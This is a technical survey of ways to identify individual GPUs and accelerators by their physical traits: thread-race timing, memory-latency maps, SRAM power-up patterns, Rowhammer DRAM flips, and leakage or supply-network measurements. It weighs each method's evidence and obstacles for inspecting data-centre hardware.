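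*LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) moved the race to WebGPU, a newer browser interface for general computation. Each thread that gets the lock adds one to a shared counter and writes the count in its own slot in a list, so the list records the order in which the threads got the lock. On six identical machines with GTX 1650 cards, the race was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome. On four Galaxy S23 phones it was 310 times faster and 1.8 times as accurate, although DrawnApart ran so slowly on the phones that the comparison used only 62 of its fingerprints. The paper plots accuracy on a scale marked up to 60%, which suggests that even the race often identified the wrong machine out of six. DrawnApart had reached a much higher 95.8% on ten GTX 1650 cards with the GPU's own timer, so a method's accuracy on one set of machines may not carry over to another set with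 the same card.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) describes a method without a lock, called AtomicIncrement. Many threads read a shared counter and add one to it in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. Each thread therefore receives a different number, and the numbers give the order in which the threads reached the counter. A classifier picked the right device from a pool of 500 in 70% of cases. This is the largest pool in which a race between threads has been tried, but the abstract does not specify how many of the 500 devices had the same GPU model. If most had different models, the 70% would partly measure how well the method recognises models.

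Tee and Happel adapted this race for data-centre GPUs and made it depend on a seed, a number that the inspector chooses. The same GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed, so its owner cannot answer a new request by replaying an old reply. The program works as follows:

1. Run some warm-up work on the GPU, then set a shared counter to zero.
2. Use the seed to start a generator of pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come out the same whenever the seed is the same.
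3. In each round, let the generator choose one thread in every SM and a delay for that thread.
4. Have each chosen thread wait for its delay, then read the counter and add one to it in a single step. Store the number it read.
5. At regular intervals, make all the SMs wait for one another before they go on. Tee and Happel included this to disturb the race further.
6. After the last round, join the stored numbers from all the SMs into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

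A small timing difference between GPUs can change the list. Suppose a round uses three SMs. The generator gives A, B and C delays of 40, 44 and 41 cycles, and their requests then take 12, 6 and 10 cycles to reach the counter. The requests arrive after 52, 50 and 51 cycles, so B reads 0, C reads 1 and A reads 2. On another GPU of the same model, C's request takes 8 cycles instead of 10 and arrives after 49, so C reads 0 and B reads 1. With other delays, the same two-cycle difference might not change the list, so the program runs many rounds with different delays.

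Only one thread per SM races at a time, because competition between threads in the same SM would add noise. Tee and Happel worked out these details by trial and error. They note that the GPU's internal design is proprietary and that they did not deeply understand why one version worked better than another.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, or 480 runs in all. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrollment record and the other two as new measurements, and the results cover every such split. They therefore compared each new measurement with 192 recorded fingerprints, and they trained no classifier. The 98.8% accuracy for a single new run has a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%, and the 100% accuracy for the better of two runs has an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

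The second run helped because a GPU occasionally produced a fingerprint far from its usual one. Taking the better of two runs would also give a substitute GPU two chances to come close to the recorded fingerprint. This did no harm with the nearest-match rule, but an inspector who uses an acceptance threshold would have to set it to account for both runs.

The 480 runs make up 240 separate pairs, and 240 successes in 240 independent trials would give exactly the interval of 98.5% to 100%. This interval describes how reliably the program would recognise these 24 GPUs if someone measured them again under the same conditions, not how often two other H200s would have similar fingerprints.

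Tee and Happel also report no test like the processor swap. A rented GPU comes with a particular server, driver and cooling system, and runs made close together would share the GPU's temperature and memory layout. So some of the differences between the 24 H200s may come from the server or the session. Tee and Happel say that the effects of transport, power cycling and temperature changes still need to be tested.

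### Mapping how far each SM is from memory

In a third approach, used by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a program measures how long each SM takes to fetch data from different parts of the GPU's memory. The program runs one block of threads on each SM, and the SMs fetch data one at a time. Each read gives a thread the address of the next, so the thread must finish one read before starting another. The reads also skip the small cache inside the SM. Dividing the total time by the number of reads gives the delay between that SM and that part of memory, and repeating this for all SMs and many parts of memory gives a table of delays.

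Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090, a consumer card, with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. They took 32 delays from each of the first card's 170 SMs and the second card's 188, and rescaled each SM's delays to remove differences in overall level and spread. For every SM, they then found the most similar of the other 357. It was always on the same card, which is the 100% separation they report.

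This result does not show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model, because the two cards are different products, with 96 and 128 mebibytes of second-level cache and different numbers of SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this, and rely on earlier work for the claim that same-model GPUs differ too. One paper they cite, *Rendered Insecure* (2018) by Hoda Naghibijouybari and colleagues, used a GPU to find out which websites a person visits and when they press keys, according to Laor and colleagues. The other, *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) by Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues, is about covert channels and spying in multi-GPU systems. Finding out what a GPU is doing is a different problem from recognising which GPU it is, so these papers are weak support for the claim. The tests of DrawnApart and of the seeded race are better support, although they measured different things.

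The separation test also doesn't show whether the same card would have counted as a different one after a restart. Alpay and Alpay report how closely a card's map agreed with itself, but only within a single run. All the SMs on one card read from the same arrangement of memory, which may be why they resembled each other.

Their measurements on three rented data-centre GPUs, an Nvidia V100, an H200 and a B200, are more useful for understanding what the delays depend on. The H200's 132 SMs fell into two groups of 66, and a read from one group to the other group's side of the chip took 31 extra cycles. The B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon joined in one package, showed two groups of 74 and a delay of 30 extra cycles. The V100 showed no division. These patterns come from the design, so an inspector could use them to check that a chip is an H200, but every H200 should show the same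 division.

### What makes the timings differ?

Laor and colleagues attribute their results to small differences in speed between execution units, which process variation would produce. But a program on a GPU normally measures time in whole clock cycles, and a slightly slow gate does not change how many cycles a calculation takes. In preliminary experiments for *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations*, Li, Fu and Luo found that the fastest core on a GPU could have up to 2.2 times the frequency of the slowest. Their scheme detects this with a timing circuit that the manufacturer would have to add to every core. Cores that share a clock all run at the same speed, so without such circuits a program cannot measure how much faster some of them could run.

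The differences may therefore have another source. Laor and colleagues put the physical cause outside the scope of their 2026 version, and none of these studies isolates it. The differences have at least four possible causes besides ordinary variation in gate delay.

#### Disabled SMs

Large chips often have defects, so Nvidia designs them with more SMs than it sells and disables some at the factory. The full design behind the H200 has 144 SMs, and the product has 132. The 12 disabled SMs can differ from chip to chip. If a program numbers the working SMs from 0 to 131, SM 57 may sit in slightly different places on two H200s. Its requests would then take a different number of cycles to reach the shared counter on each chip, even if both chips had identical transistors.

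This explanation fits the seeded race well, because the race measures such differences in arrival time. It also fits the two cards that Alpay and Alpay compared. Nvidia builds both from one chip design with 192 SMs but enables a different number on each, and the cards' average delays for the 32 parts of memory had a correlation of only 0.62. However, the difference in cache size could also have caused the low correlation.

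Disabled units cannot explain all of DrawnApart's results. The GPU in the i5-8500 machines has 24 execution units, the full number for that Intel design, so those machines had no disabled units to tell them apart. The classifier still identified 55.5% of them correctly, against 6.7% by chance. Those chips must differ in some other way, which may not be what distinguishes one H200 from another.

#### Routing

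Requests travel from the SMs to memory through a network of wires and switches on the chip. Alpay and Alpay attribute their map of delays to this network. Position matters strongly, since crossing between the two halves of an H200 or B200 adds about 30 cycles. But all chips of one model have the same network, so routing can distinguish two of them only if something else differs, such as which SMs are in use or where in memory the data sits.

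#### Memory mapping

The driver decides where in memory to put the shared counter. A GPU spreads its addresses over many sections of cache, so the counter's distance from a particular group of SMs may depend on its address. The driver may choose a different address after a restart or when other programs are using memory. The fingerprint would then depend partly on the current session.

Restarts changed some of DrawnApart's fingerprints. Laor and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten Ivy Bridge machines, rebooted them and tested it again. It identified 50.3% of the new fingerprints correctly, compared with 93.0% in the main test. Some machines kept their fingerprints through every restart, while others' fingerprints changed a great deal each time. A reboot doesn't change the transistors or the factory settings, so part of the fingerprint must come from something that the computer sets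 up each time it starts. Memory mapping is one possibility, but the test does not show that it is the cause.

The fingerprint also depends on the software. A classifier trained on fingerprints from version 80 of Chrome was right about 90% of the time on other releases of that version, but only about 60% of the time on version 81. Training on both versions restored the accuracy to about 90%. A new version might, for example, assign points to execution units differently, which would rearrange the list of times even though the GPU hadn't changed. An inspector may therefore have to enroll a chip again when its driver changes.

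#### Clock behaviour

GPUs adjust their clock speed to temperature and power use. A chip that leaks more current runs hotter and may slow down sooner. DrawnApart measures time in fractions of a second rather than in cycles, and Laor and colleagues gave the classifier the raw times, so the classifier could have used a chip's overall speed as well as the differences between its units. A group of WebGL experts who looked at the results suggested that they might come from differences in power consumption and in how the chips respond to temperature. Laor and colleagues think only the manufacturers know enough to test either explanation.

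A uniform change in clock speed should matter less in a race, because if all the SMs slow down by 1%, they still reach the counter in much the same order. The order could change if the SMs and the memory run on separate clocks and only one clock slows down. Administrators can generally fix the clock speeds of data-centre GPUs, so an inspector could test for this by doing so and checking whether the fingerprint stays the same.

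Separate clocks can also let ordinary process variation change a cycle count. A signal that passes from a part of the chip with one clock to a part with another has to wait for the next tick on the far side. If it arrives very close to a tick, a difference of a few picoseconds determines whether it catches that tick or waits a full cycle for the next, which can change the outcome of a race. Contention may enlarge small differences in a similar way. In the tests that stalled several execution units at once, the hyperbolic sine often worked better than other operations on Intel GPUs. Laor and colleagues suspect this is because the units have to compete for a smaller number of circuits that can calculate it.

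### How many chips could share a fingerprint?

If the fingerprint comes from random variation in many separate places on the chip, two chips should almost never match by accident. The other causes allow many more accidental matches, and the number can be estimated when the cause is disabled SMs.

The SMs in the H200's design come in 72 pairs, arranged in eight clusters of nine pairs each. Suppose Nvidia disables whole pairs, so that every H200 lacks 6 of the 72. There are about 156 million ways to choose those 6. If all these combinations were equally common and the program could tell them all apart, a stock of 20,000 H200s would contain about one case of two chips with the same SMs disabled, which an inspector could probably accept.

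The program might recover much less than the full arrangement. If SMs in the same cluster are all about equally far from memory, the timings may reveal only how many pairs are missing from each cluster. There are 1,716 ways to spread six missing pairs over eight clusters, so in a stock of 20,000 chips, an average of about 12 would share each fingerprint. The arrangements are also unlikely to be equally common. A chip with no defects still has to lose six pairs, and the factory might use a standard pattern for such chips. If 5% of the stock had that pattern, 1,000 accelerators would share the same fingerprint.

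A fingerprint that came only from clock behaviour would be even less useful for identifying a chip. Clock behaviour may provide only one or two numbers per chip, and if the program could distinguish 20 levels of speed, each level would contain an average of 1,000 of the 20,000 accelerators. A fingerprint that came only from memory mapping would not identify a chip, because it could change at the next restart.

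The test on 24 H200s is too small to show which of these is closest to the truth. Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs. If there were only 1,716 equally common fingerprints, there would be about an 85% chance that no two of the 24 GPUs had the same one, so perfect accuracy would be likely even if fingerprints were widely shared. A group of 300 H200s would form 44,850 pairs, of which about 26 should match if there were only 1,716 fingerprints. Finding no matches in a group of that size would rule out a number that low.

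## Does memory power up in a pattern that identifies the chip, and can anyone read it?

On-chip memory does power up in a pattern that can identify the chip, and researchers understand the cause much better than they understand the timing differences between GPUs. Most SRAM cells settle to the same value each time the power comes on, but a given cell's value varies randomly from chip to chip. An H200 has more than 100 megabytes of SRAM in its registers and caches, so two chips would almost never share a pattern by chance. It is hard to read the pattern before the chip or its software erases it. A European project did so on a consumer graphics card in 2012, but the method stopped working after a driver update and failed on a newer card.

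### Why a cell prefers 0 or 1

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, which are circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so if the first outputs a 1, the second outputs a 0, which keeps the first at 1. The cell therefore has two stable states and stays in one of them as long as it has power. The remaining two transistors connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it.

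With the power off, both outputs are at zero volts. When power returns, each inverter receives a 0 and starts to drive its output toward 1, but only one output can stay there. Suppose the transistor that pulls up the first inverter's output has a threshold voltage 20 millivolts lower than its counterpart in the second. It begins to conduct slightly earlier, so the first output rises ahead of the second. That rise holds the second output down, which helps the first rise further, and the cell ends up at 1. With the opposite mismatch, it ends up at 0.

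Guajardo, Kumar and colleagues (2007), in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Public-Key Crypto for FPGA IP Protection*, explain that designers make the transistors in a cell's inverters especially weak so that the chip can overwrite the cell easily. This makes the transistors very sensitive to random atomic-scale variation, which does not depend on their position on the chip. The cell's power-up value also depends on the difference between two adjacent transistors, so systematic variation mostly cancels.

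Electrical noise gives the cell a small random push at each power-up. If the mismatch is much larger than the noise, the cell takes the same value every time. If the mismatch is close to zero, the noise determines the value. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, call the first kind strong cells and the second kind weak cells. Strong cells identify the chip, while weak ones mostly add errors. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports 51 power-ups of microcontrollers from three families at 20 °C, in which most cells started as 1 either every time or never.

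The size of the noise determines how many cells change between readings. If the mismatch and the noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σₘ and σₙ, the expected share of cells that differ between two readings of one chip is

share = (1/π) × arccos( σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₙ²) )

If the noise is one-tenth as large as the mismatch, the share is about 4.5%, close to what researchers have measured on real chips at a steady temperature.

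The number of cells that start as 1 would be a poor fingerprint. *Silicon Dating* found that this number is very similar across devices of the same type, which helps with the paper's aim of recognising used chips. To recognise an individual chip, an inspector has to record which cells start as 1.

### How many cells does an inspector need?

Suppose an inspector records the power-up values of 1,024 cells on a chip. On average, two readings of the same chip differ in 10% of the cells, and readings of two different chips differ in 50%. The cells behave independently. The inspector accepts a chip if fewer than 256 of its cells (25%) differ from the record.

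The number of differing cells then follows a binomial distribution. For *n* cells that each differ with probability *p*, its mean is *n* × *p* and its standard deviation is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

| Comparison | Mean number of differing cells | Standard deviation | Distance from the mean to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip | 102.4 | 9.6 | 153.6 cells, or 16 standard deviations |
| Different chips | 512 | 16 | 256 cells, or 16 standard deviations |

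Each kind of error would occur less than once in 10⁴⁰ comparisons, so in practice neither would occur with any real stock of accelerators. A thousand cells are only about a millionth of the SRAM on an H200.

Correlated cells weaken this result considerably. Suppose the 1,024 cells come in 64 groups of 16, and all the cells in a group match the record together or differ from it together. The means stay at 10% and 50%, but the pattern contains only 64 independent bits. The standard deviations become four times as large, so the threshold lies 4 standard deviations from each mean. A different chip would pass about once in 82,000 comparisons, and the right chip would fail about once in 2,200. An inspector who checked 20,000 accelerators would wrongly reject about nine of them. A cheat with 20,000 spare chips would have about a one-in-five chance of finding one that passed for a given enrolled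 chip.

Bias makes the power-up patterns of different chips more alike. If every cell on every chip has a 90% chance of preferring 1, two chips differ on average in only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of their cells, and almost any substitute would pass the 25% threshold. If the chance is 70%, they differ in 42%, which is still well above the threshold. An inspector can make up for moderate correlation or bias by reading more cells, but has to measure real chips to know how many.

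### Measurements on chips whose memory is easy to read

*Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications in Device Identification* (Holcomb, 2007) describes a system for identifying radio-frequency tags, which are too cheap to carry extra security circuits. The system uses the tag's existing SRAM, taking a fixed identity from the threshold mismatch and random numbers from the noise. In 2009 Holcomb, Wayne Burleson and Kevin Fu reported that 8 bytes of power-up state could identify any one of 5,120 memory circuits, and estimated that 24 bytes would distinguish all the circuits of that kind ever produced.

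Also in 2007, Guajardo, Kumar and colleagues at Philips published *FPGA Intrinsic PUFs and Their Use in IP Protection*, which tested the memory built into FPGAs. They wanted to stop people from copying one FPGA's configuration file onto another. If the file worked only with a key derived from one chip's power-up pattern, a copy would be useless on any other chip. They measured four blocks of memory on two FPGAs repeatedly for about two weeks, and less than 4% of the bits changed. Filling the memory with zeros or ones before a restart had little effect, with at most 4.5% of the bits differing from the enrollment record. Changing the temperature had a larger effect, with up to 12% differing.

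The Philips group also compared strings of 8,190 bytes from different blocks and different FPGAs. The average distance was 3.57% within a chip and 49.97% between blocks, and the between-block distances had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. An acceptance threshold of 25% would be more than 80 standard deviations below the between-block average.

The standard deviation also roughly indicates how independent the cells were. If all 65,520 bits in a string had been independent and unbiased, it would have been about 0.2 percentage points. The reported 0.3 corresponds to about 28,000 independent bits. Correlation and bias therefore seem to have removed about half the information in the pattern, but enough remains that the loss hardly matters.

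In a larger test, described in *PUFs*, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues put five types of PUF on 96 chips made for the purpose in a 65-nanometre process, including four 8-kilobyte blocks of SRAM per chip. The SRAM patterns stayed nearly the same under different operating conditions, and patterns from different blocks appeared independent. Only one other type, which compares the frequencies of ring oscillators, did about as well, although some of its responses were easier to guess. More recently, Zeinzinger and colleagues measured 28 microcontroller boards, 14 each of two closely related models. At 25 °C, new readings differed from the chip's reference pattern by an average of 3.87% on one model and 4.24% on the other.

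All of these researchers could read the memory before anything had overwritten it. Some FPGAs prevent this by initialising their memory at power-up. For these chips, *The Butterfly PUF* (Kumar, Guajardo and colleagues) proposed a circuit that uses the FPGA's configurable logic to imitate how an SRAM cell starts up. Unlike an FPGA's owner, a GPU's owner cannot add such a circuit after buying the chip.

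### The search for a readable pattern in PC processors

In 2012, researchers in a project called PUFFIN, short for Physically Unclonable Functions Found in Standard PC Components, announced that they could tell apparently identical graphics processors apart with software alone. According to Threatpost's *Authentication Implications in Uniquely Identifiable Graphics Cards*, the partners were universities in Eindhoven, Darmstadt and Leuven and the Dutch security company Intrinsic-ID. The project had a budget of $1.65 million and was due to run until 2015. It aimed to let people log in to online accounts with hardware they already owned.

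Patrizio (2012), in *Your GPU's “Fingerprint” Could Lead to New Security Methods*, describes how the group came across the pattern. Its members used GPUs for heavy cryptographic calculations and had gained access to the chips' SRAM to speed up their programs. When they checked whether the memory still held its previous contents, they found what looked like a PUF. The group had tried only Nvidia GPUs, but Daniel Bernstein, one of its members, expected the same variation in the SRAM of other manufacturers' chips. He was less sure that software could read it: "Whether we can get access from software is a new game for every processor."

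Three years later, *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) reported in detail on the registers and cache of ordinary AMD processors and the memory of graphics cards. PUFFIN partly funded the work.

#### Processor registers

Van Aubel and colleagues looked for registers that the computer would not use while starting up, and chose a set that normally serves for calculations on several numbers at once. They then tried to read these registers at three successively earlier points:

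1. They changed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to save the registers before any other kernel code could use them. On the second processor core the registers contained only zeros. On the first they contained leftover data, including readable fragments of text from the program that had loaded the kernel.
2. They changed that program, the bootloader, to read the registers as soon as possible. On one machine every register but one contained zeros, and the last held a fixed value that the computer's start-up firmware had used to fill memory.
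3. They replaced the start-up firmware itself with an open-source version, coreboot, and read the registers there. All of them contained zeros, including six that no earlier code had touched.

The third result shows that the processor itself had cleared the registers. AMD's manual states that the processor sets them to zero at power-up, so changing the software could not have recovered the pattern.

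#### Processor cache

The cache looked more promising, because the processor briefly uses part of it as working memory before the main memory is ready. AMD's start-up code fills this part with zeros. Van Aubel and colleagues first replaced the zeros with a known pattern, to check that they were reading the right memory, and then removed the filling step. The cache still contained mostly zeros, and the rest was data the start-up code had just written. They concluded that the processor clears the cache before anyone can read it.

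#### Graphics memory

The GPU experiment used the GTX 295, a gaming card from 2009 that carries two GPUs. Each GPU has 30 multiprocessors, the forerunners of today's SMs, and each multiprocessor has 16 kilobytes of SRAM that programmers can use directly. A short CUDA program set aside nearly all of this memory, wrote nothing to it, and copied its contents to the card's main memory, where the computer could read them. The program recovered 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes on each GPU. The remaining 720 bytes held information the GPU needed to run the program.

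As expected of uninitialised SRAM, the memory returned to almost the same pattern after the power had been off, even when the researchers had overwritten it beforehand. Across the 17 GPUs they tested, readings from different GPUs differed by 40% to 60%, while repeated readings from the GPU they plotted differed by about 5%. They could have told all 17 apart with an acceptance threshold of 25%.

The between-chip distances varied far more than they would if every cell were independent. If the roughly 131,000 readable bits in one multiprocessor were independent and unbiased, almost every comparison would fall within one percentage point of 50%. The observed range of 40% to 60% is closer to what a few hundred independent bits would produce. This may be because some multiprocessors had more ones than others, or because groups of cells varied together. The 17 GPUs were still easy to distinguish,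 but the pattern contains much less information than the same number of independent bits would.

The method soon stopped working because large parts of the memory appeared to have been cleared after the researchers installed a different version of Nvidia's driver. A newer Nvidia card gave no power-up data in the same tests, and cards from ATI, the graphics brand owned by AMD, had never given any. Van Aubel and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers were deliberately suppressing the behaviour. Earlier research had found that GPUs could expose one program's data to the next and had recommended clearing the memory to prevent this.

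| Hardware | Memory | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|
| Two AMD processors | Registers | Zeros and data left by start-up software |
| AMD E-350 processor | Level-2 cache | Zeros and data left by start-up software |
| Nvidia GTX 295, original driver | Shared memory | A usable pattern on all 17 GPUs |
| Nvidia GTX 295, different driver | Shared memory | Large parts cleared, no usable pattern |
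| Newer Nvidia card | Shared memory | No power-up data |
| ATI cards | SRAM | No power-up data |

Changing the driver did not alter the transistors, so the GTX 295 presumably still had its fingerprint, but the new driver erased the power-up pattern before a program could read it. On the AMD processors, the hardware cleared the memory, so no choice of software would have made the pattern readable.

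### What stands in the way on a data-centre accelerator?

None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator, so the difficulties with one have to be inferred from how such chips start up.

An inspector would first have to cut the accelerator's power, which would stop the owner's work. Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that restarting an ARM microcontroller generally leaves its SRAM powered, so the old contents survive and no new pattern forms. If the same is true of an accelerator, restarting the server might not be enough. The inspector would also have to see the power go off, because the owner could have written any data that survived a restart.

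The next difficulty is error correction. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs protect much of their SRAM with check bits, which the GTX 295 did not have. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. The chip calculates the check bits from the data when it writes a word, then recalculates and compares them when it reads the word back. At power-up, the check bits are as random as the data, so the chance that they match is 1 in 256. In about 28% of words, the mismatch looks like a single wrong bit, and the chip flips a bit that was never wrong. In the remaining 71%, it looks like an error too large to correct.

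A program that read such memory at power-up would therefore get many error reports instead of a clean pattern. To avoid this, the chip or its firmware has to write valid contents to the protected memory before normal use, which erases the fingerprint. Accelerator designers thus have a reason to clear SRAM even if they do not care about secrecy. Operators who rent the same accelerator to successive customers have another reason, which is to keep data from leaking between them.

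Repairing faulty cells is a smaller problem. Manufacturers build spare rows of memory into large chips to replace defective ones. If the factory makes the replacement permanently, the same spare cells are read every time and become part of the fingerprint. A repair made after enrollment would change only the affected row. Replacing 128 of 65,536 cells, for example, would change about 64 bits, or 0.1% of the pattern. But if the chip tests its memory for faults at start-up by writing to it, the test would destroy the pattern.

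Van Aubel and colleagues could look for the pattern very early in the AMD processor's startup because they could replace the firmware. They had chosen a motherboard that coreboot supported and whose firmware chip sat in a socket. An inspector cannot replace the firmware on a recent Nvidia GPU, because the GPU uses code in read-only memory to authenticate its firmware before running it. An ordinary CUDA program starts only after the firmware has run and the driver has set up the GPU. The inspector also could not use a driver from 2012, because it would not support the chip.

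Nvidia could remove some of these obstacles by signing a special version of the firmware that copies a block of SRAM, including the check bits, before clearing it. This might work on accelerators already in use if the firmware does the clearing, but not if the hardware does it first, as on the AMD processors. Nvidia's start-up firmware is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily find out which one clears the memory. The factory's test circuits might provide another way to read the memory, but an inspector would face the same locks and worries about secret keys as with a clock sweep.

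Van Aubel and colleagues think CPU manufacturers could make the power-up state available on future chips with fairly small modifications. They would prefer a design in which the raw pattern never leaves the chip, because anyone who can read it can also copy it and impersonate the machine. With either design, the inspector would have to trust the manufacturer's firmware or circuits to report the real pattern, much as with attestation.

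### Could the main memory be used instead?

Programs can freely use an accelerator's main memory while the accelerator is running. This memory is DRAM, in which each cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away at a rate that varies from cell to cell, so researchers can get a fingerprint by provoking errors and recording where they occur, without having to read the memory at power-up.

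Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FPHammer*, provoked the errors with Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain rows of memory repeatedly and quickly. This makes cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge faster, which flips some of their bits. The positions of the flipped bits are the fingerprint. The team took 20 fingerprints from each of two 8-gigabyte Samsung modules from the same production batch. On average, 88% of the flips in a new fingerprint had already appeared in three earlier ones from the same module, and none had appeared in those from the other module. A fingerprint took about 21 minutes to collect, but a version that took just over 4 minutes was nearly as repeatable.

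The team then fingerprinted eight computers, changed their network addresses, reinstalled the operating system on one, and recognised all eight again. When the team replaced two of the computers, the method correctly matched neither replacement to a recorded fingerprint.

These fingerprints come from the memory chips, so they do not identify the processor that does the computing. The *FPHammer* results suggest they may not reliably identify the memory either. Li and colleagues moved each of the two modules between three computers, and the same module gave completely different flips in each one, even though two of the computers had identical configurations. They concluded that the fingerprint belongs to the combination of module and computer, and suggested that the flips might change because of differences in voltage, firmware settings or the assignment of addresses to memory cells. If so,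 an honest owner who replaced a motherboard or changed a setting could fail an inspection. A useful test would be to return a module to its first computer and see whether the original flips reappear.

A data-centre accelerator's memory is usually stacks of DRAM chips mounted next to the compute die in the same package. The owner cannot unplug these stacks like a memory module, so recognising the memory might be reasonable evidence that the compute die is also the original. But Li and colleagues assumed memory without error correction, and data-centre accelerators normally have it. Error correction would repair isolated bit flips before a program could read them, so an inspector would need access to the chip's error logs or a way to turn the correction off.

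## What do leakage current and power draw reveal about an individual chip?

A chip's power draw can help narrow down which chip it is, but a single reading will usually match hundreds of others in a large stock. The reading is easy to get because a data-centre GPU reports its power, clock speed and temperature while it works, so an inspector would not have to restart it or provoke errors in its memory. In large clusters, GPUs of the same model differ in speed by several per cent on the same task, and the differences can last for weeks. A more distinctive fingerprint would require measuring many parts of a chip separately, which researchers have mostly done in simulation or with circuits that ordinary accelerators do not have.

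### Why leakage varies so much

A transistor leaks because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that the gate controls. The number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so the leakage current *I* follows the approximation

I ∝ exp( −Vth / (n × kT/q) )

Here *Vth* is the threshold voltage, *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *q* is the charge of an electron. The quantity *kT/q* is about 26 millivolts at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The factor *n* depends on how well the gate controls the transistor and is usually between 1 and 2.

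If the subthreshold slope factor *n* is 1.5, a transistor whose threshold voltage is 30 millivolts lower than its neighbour's leaks about 2.2 times as much current. With a supply of 0.75 volts and a threshold of 0.30 volts, the same 30-millivolt difference would make a logic gate only about 9% faster.

Leakage is just as sensitive to temperature. With a threshold of 0.30 volts, warming the chip by one degree raises leakage by about 2.6%. The threshold also falls, typically by about a millivolt per degree, which raises leakage by about as much again. An inspector who misjudged the silicon's temperature by two degrees would get the leakage wrong by about 10%, so the reading is of little use without a temperature correction.

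### How much can one reading tell an inspector?

If an inspector measures a chip's total leakage with an error one-hundredth of the spread between chips, the reading can distinguish about 100 levels, which is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits of information. In a stock of 20,000 accelerators, each level would contain 200 chips on average, with more in the levels near the middle.

A second reading adds less than 6.6 bits if it is strongly correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.99, the second reading varies only about one-seventh as much among chips with the same first reading as it does across the whole stock. It can therefore separate those chips into about 14 levels instead of 100, which adds 3.8 bits.

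The inspector therefore needs readings that depend on different parts of the chip. There are several ways to get them:

- **Input patterns.** A logic gate's inputs determine which of its transistors are off, so a different pattern of zeros and ones makes different transistors leak.
- **Supply pins.** Each pin carries more current to nearby circuits than to distant ones, so measuring the pins separately gives a rough map of the chip's leakage.
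- **Supply voltages.** Raising the supply voltage also increases leakage, by an amount that varies somewhat between transistors. But every reading still covers the whole chip, so the readings are likely to be strongly correlated.

### Working out the leakage of individual gates

With enough input patterns, an inspector could in principle calculate how much each gate leaks. Take a circuit with two gates, A and B. According to the design, each leaks 10 nanoamps when its input is 0 and 30 when its input is 1. On a particular chip, variation multiplies A's leakage by an unknown factor *a* and B's by *b*. The inspector sets A's input to 0 and B's to 1 and measures a total of 43 nanoamps, then swaps the inputs and measures 37:

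10a + 30b = 43

30a + 10b = 37

The solution is *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 1.15, so A leaks 15% less than the design predicts and B leaks 15% more. A larger circuit needs more patterns, but the method is the same. Solving for these factors is called gate-level characterisation, and the list of factors is the chip's fingerprint.

In *Trusted Integrated Circuits*, Alkabani, Koushanfar and colleagues (2008) made an early proposal to extract a chip's hidden characteristics without damaging it. Alkabani, Massey and colleagues used the idea to save power in *Input Vector Control for Post-Silicon Leakage Current Minimization*. They wanted to leave each idle circuit in the input state in which it leaks least. That state differs between chips of the same design, so they had to characterise the gates first.

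The equations do not always have a single solution. If two gates always receive the same inputs, their leakages may rise and fall together in every pattern, so the readings give only their combined leakage. Heating the circuit unevenly can separate them, because the warmer gate's share of the total increases. Wei, Nahapetian and colleagues (2012), in *Gate Characterization Using Singular Value Decomposition*, calculated changes in each gate's delay and switching power, allowing for ageing as well as process variation. Singular value decomposition can show which combinations of unknowns the readings determine well and which are too sensitive to measurement error. One application was hardware metering, which lets a designer detect chips that a factory made without permission.

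Tests of gate-level characterisation have generally used standard benchmark circuits with simulated variation, so they do not show how often the method works on real chips. A GPU would be much harder to characterise. If it had 10 billion gates and leaked 50 watts, each gate would leak about 5 nanowatts on average. A meter that resolved a tenth of a watt could not detect a change smaller than the leakage of 20 million gates. The inspector might still characterise large blocks of the chip, but would need to set the blocks' inputs through the scan chain, which manufacturers commonly lock.

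### Measuring the supply wiring

The metal wires that carry power across a chip also vary. A slightly narrower or thinner wire has a higher resistance, regardless of the threshold voltages of the transistors it feeds. Helinski, Acharyya and Plusquellic (2009) proposed a PUF based on these differences and tested it on 36 real chips made in a 65-nanometre process.

By Ohm's law, if a circuit at one point on the chip draws 1 milliamp and the supply voltage there drops by 1.2 millivolts, the wiring to that point has an equivalent resistance of 1.2 ohms. Another chip might have 1.3 ohms at the same point, and resistances measured at many points can together serve as a fingerprint. Copper's resistance rises by only about 0.4% per degree, so these measurements should vary much less with temperature than leakage does. However, this method is a physical unclonable function (PUF) that must be designed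 into the chip, and ordinary accelerators do not have the specialised circuit it needs.

More recent work avoids the extra circuit by measuring the supply network's impedance from outside. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current for an alternating signal, and it changes with frequency because the network contains capacitance and inductance as well as resistance. An instrument can send a weak signal into the supply pins at many frequencies and record each chip's impedance curve. In a simulation of 1,000 chips published in 2024, signatures from different chips differed in 49.5% of their bits on average, while repeated signatures from one chip differed in 1%.

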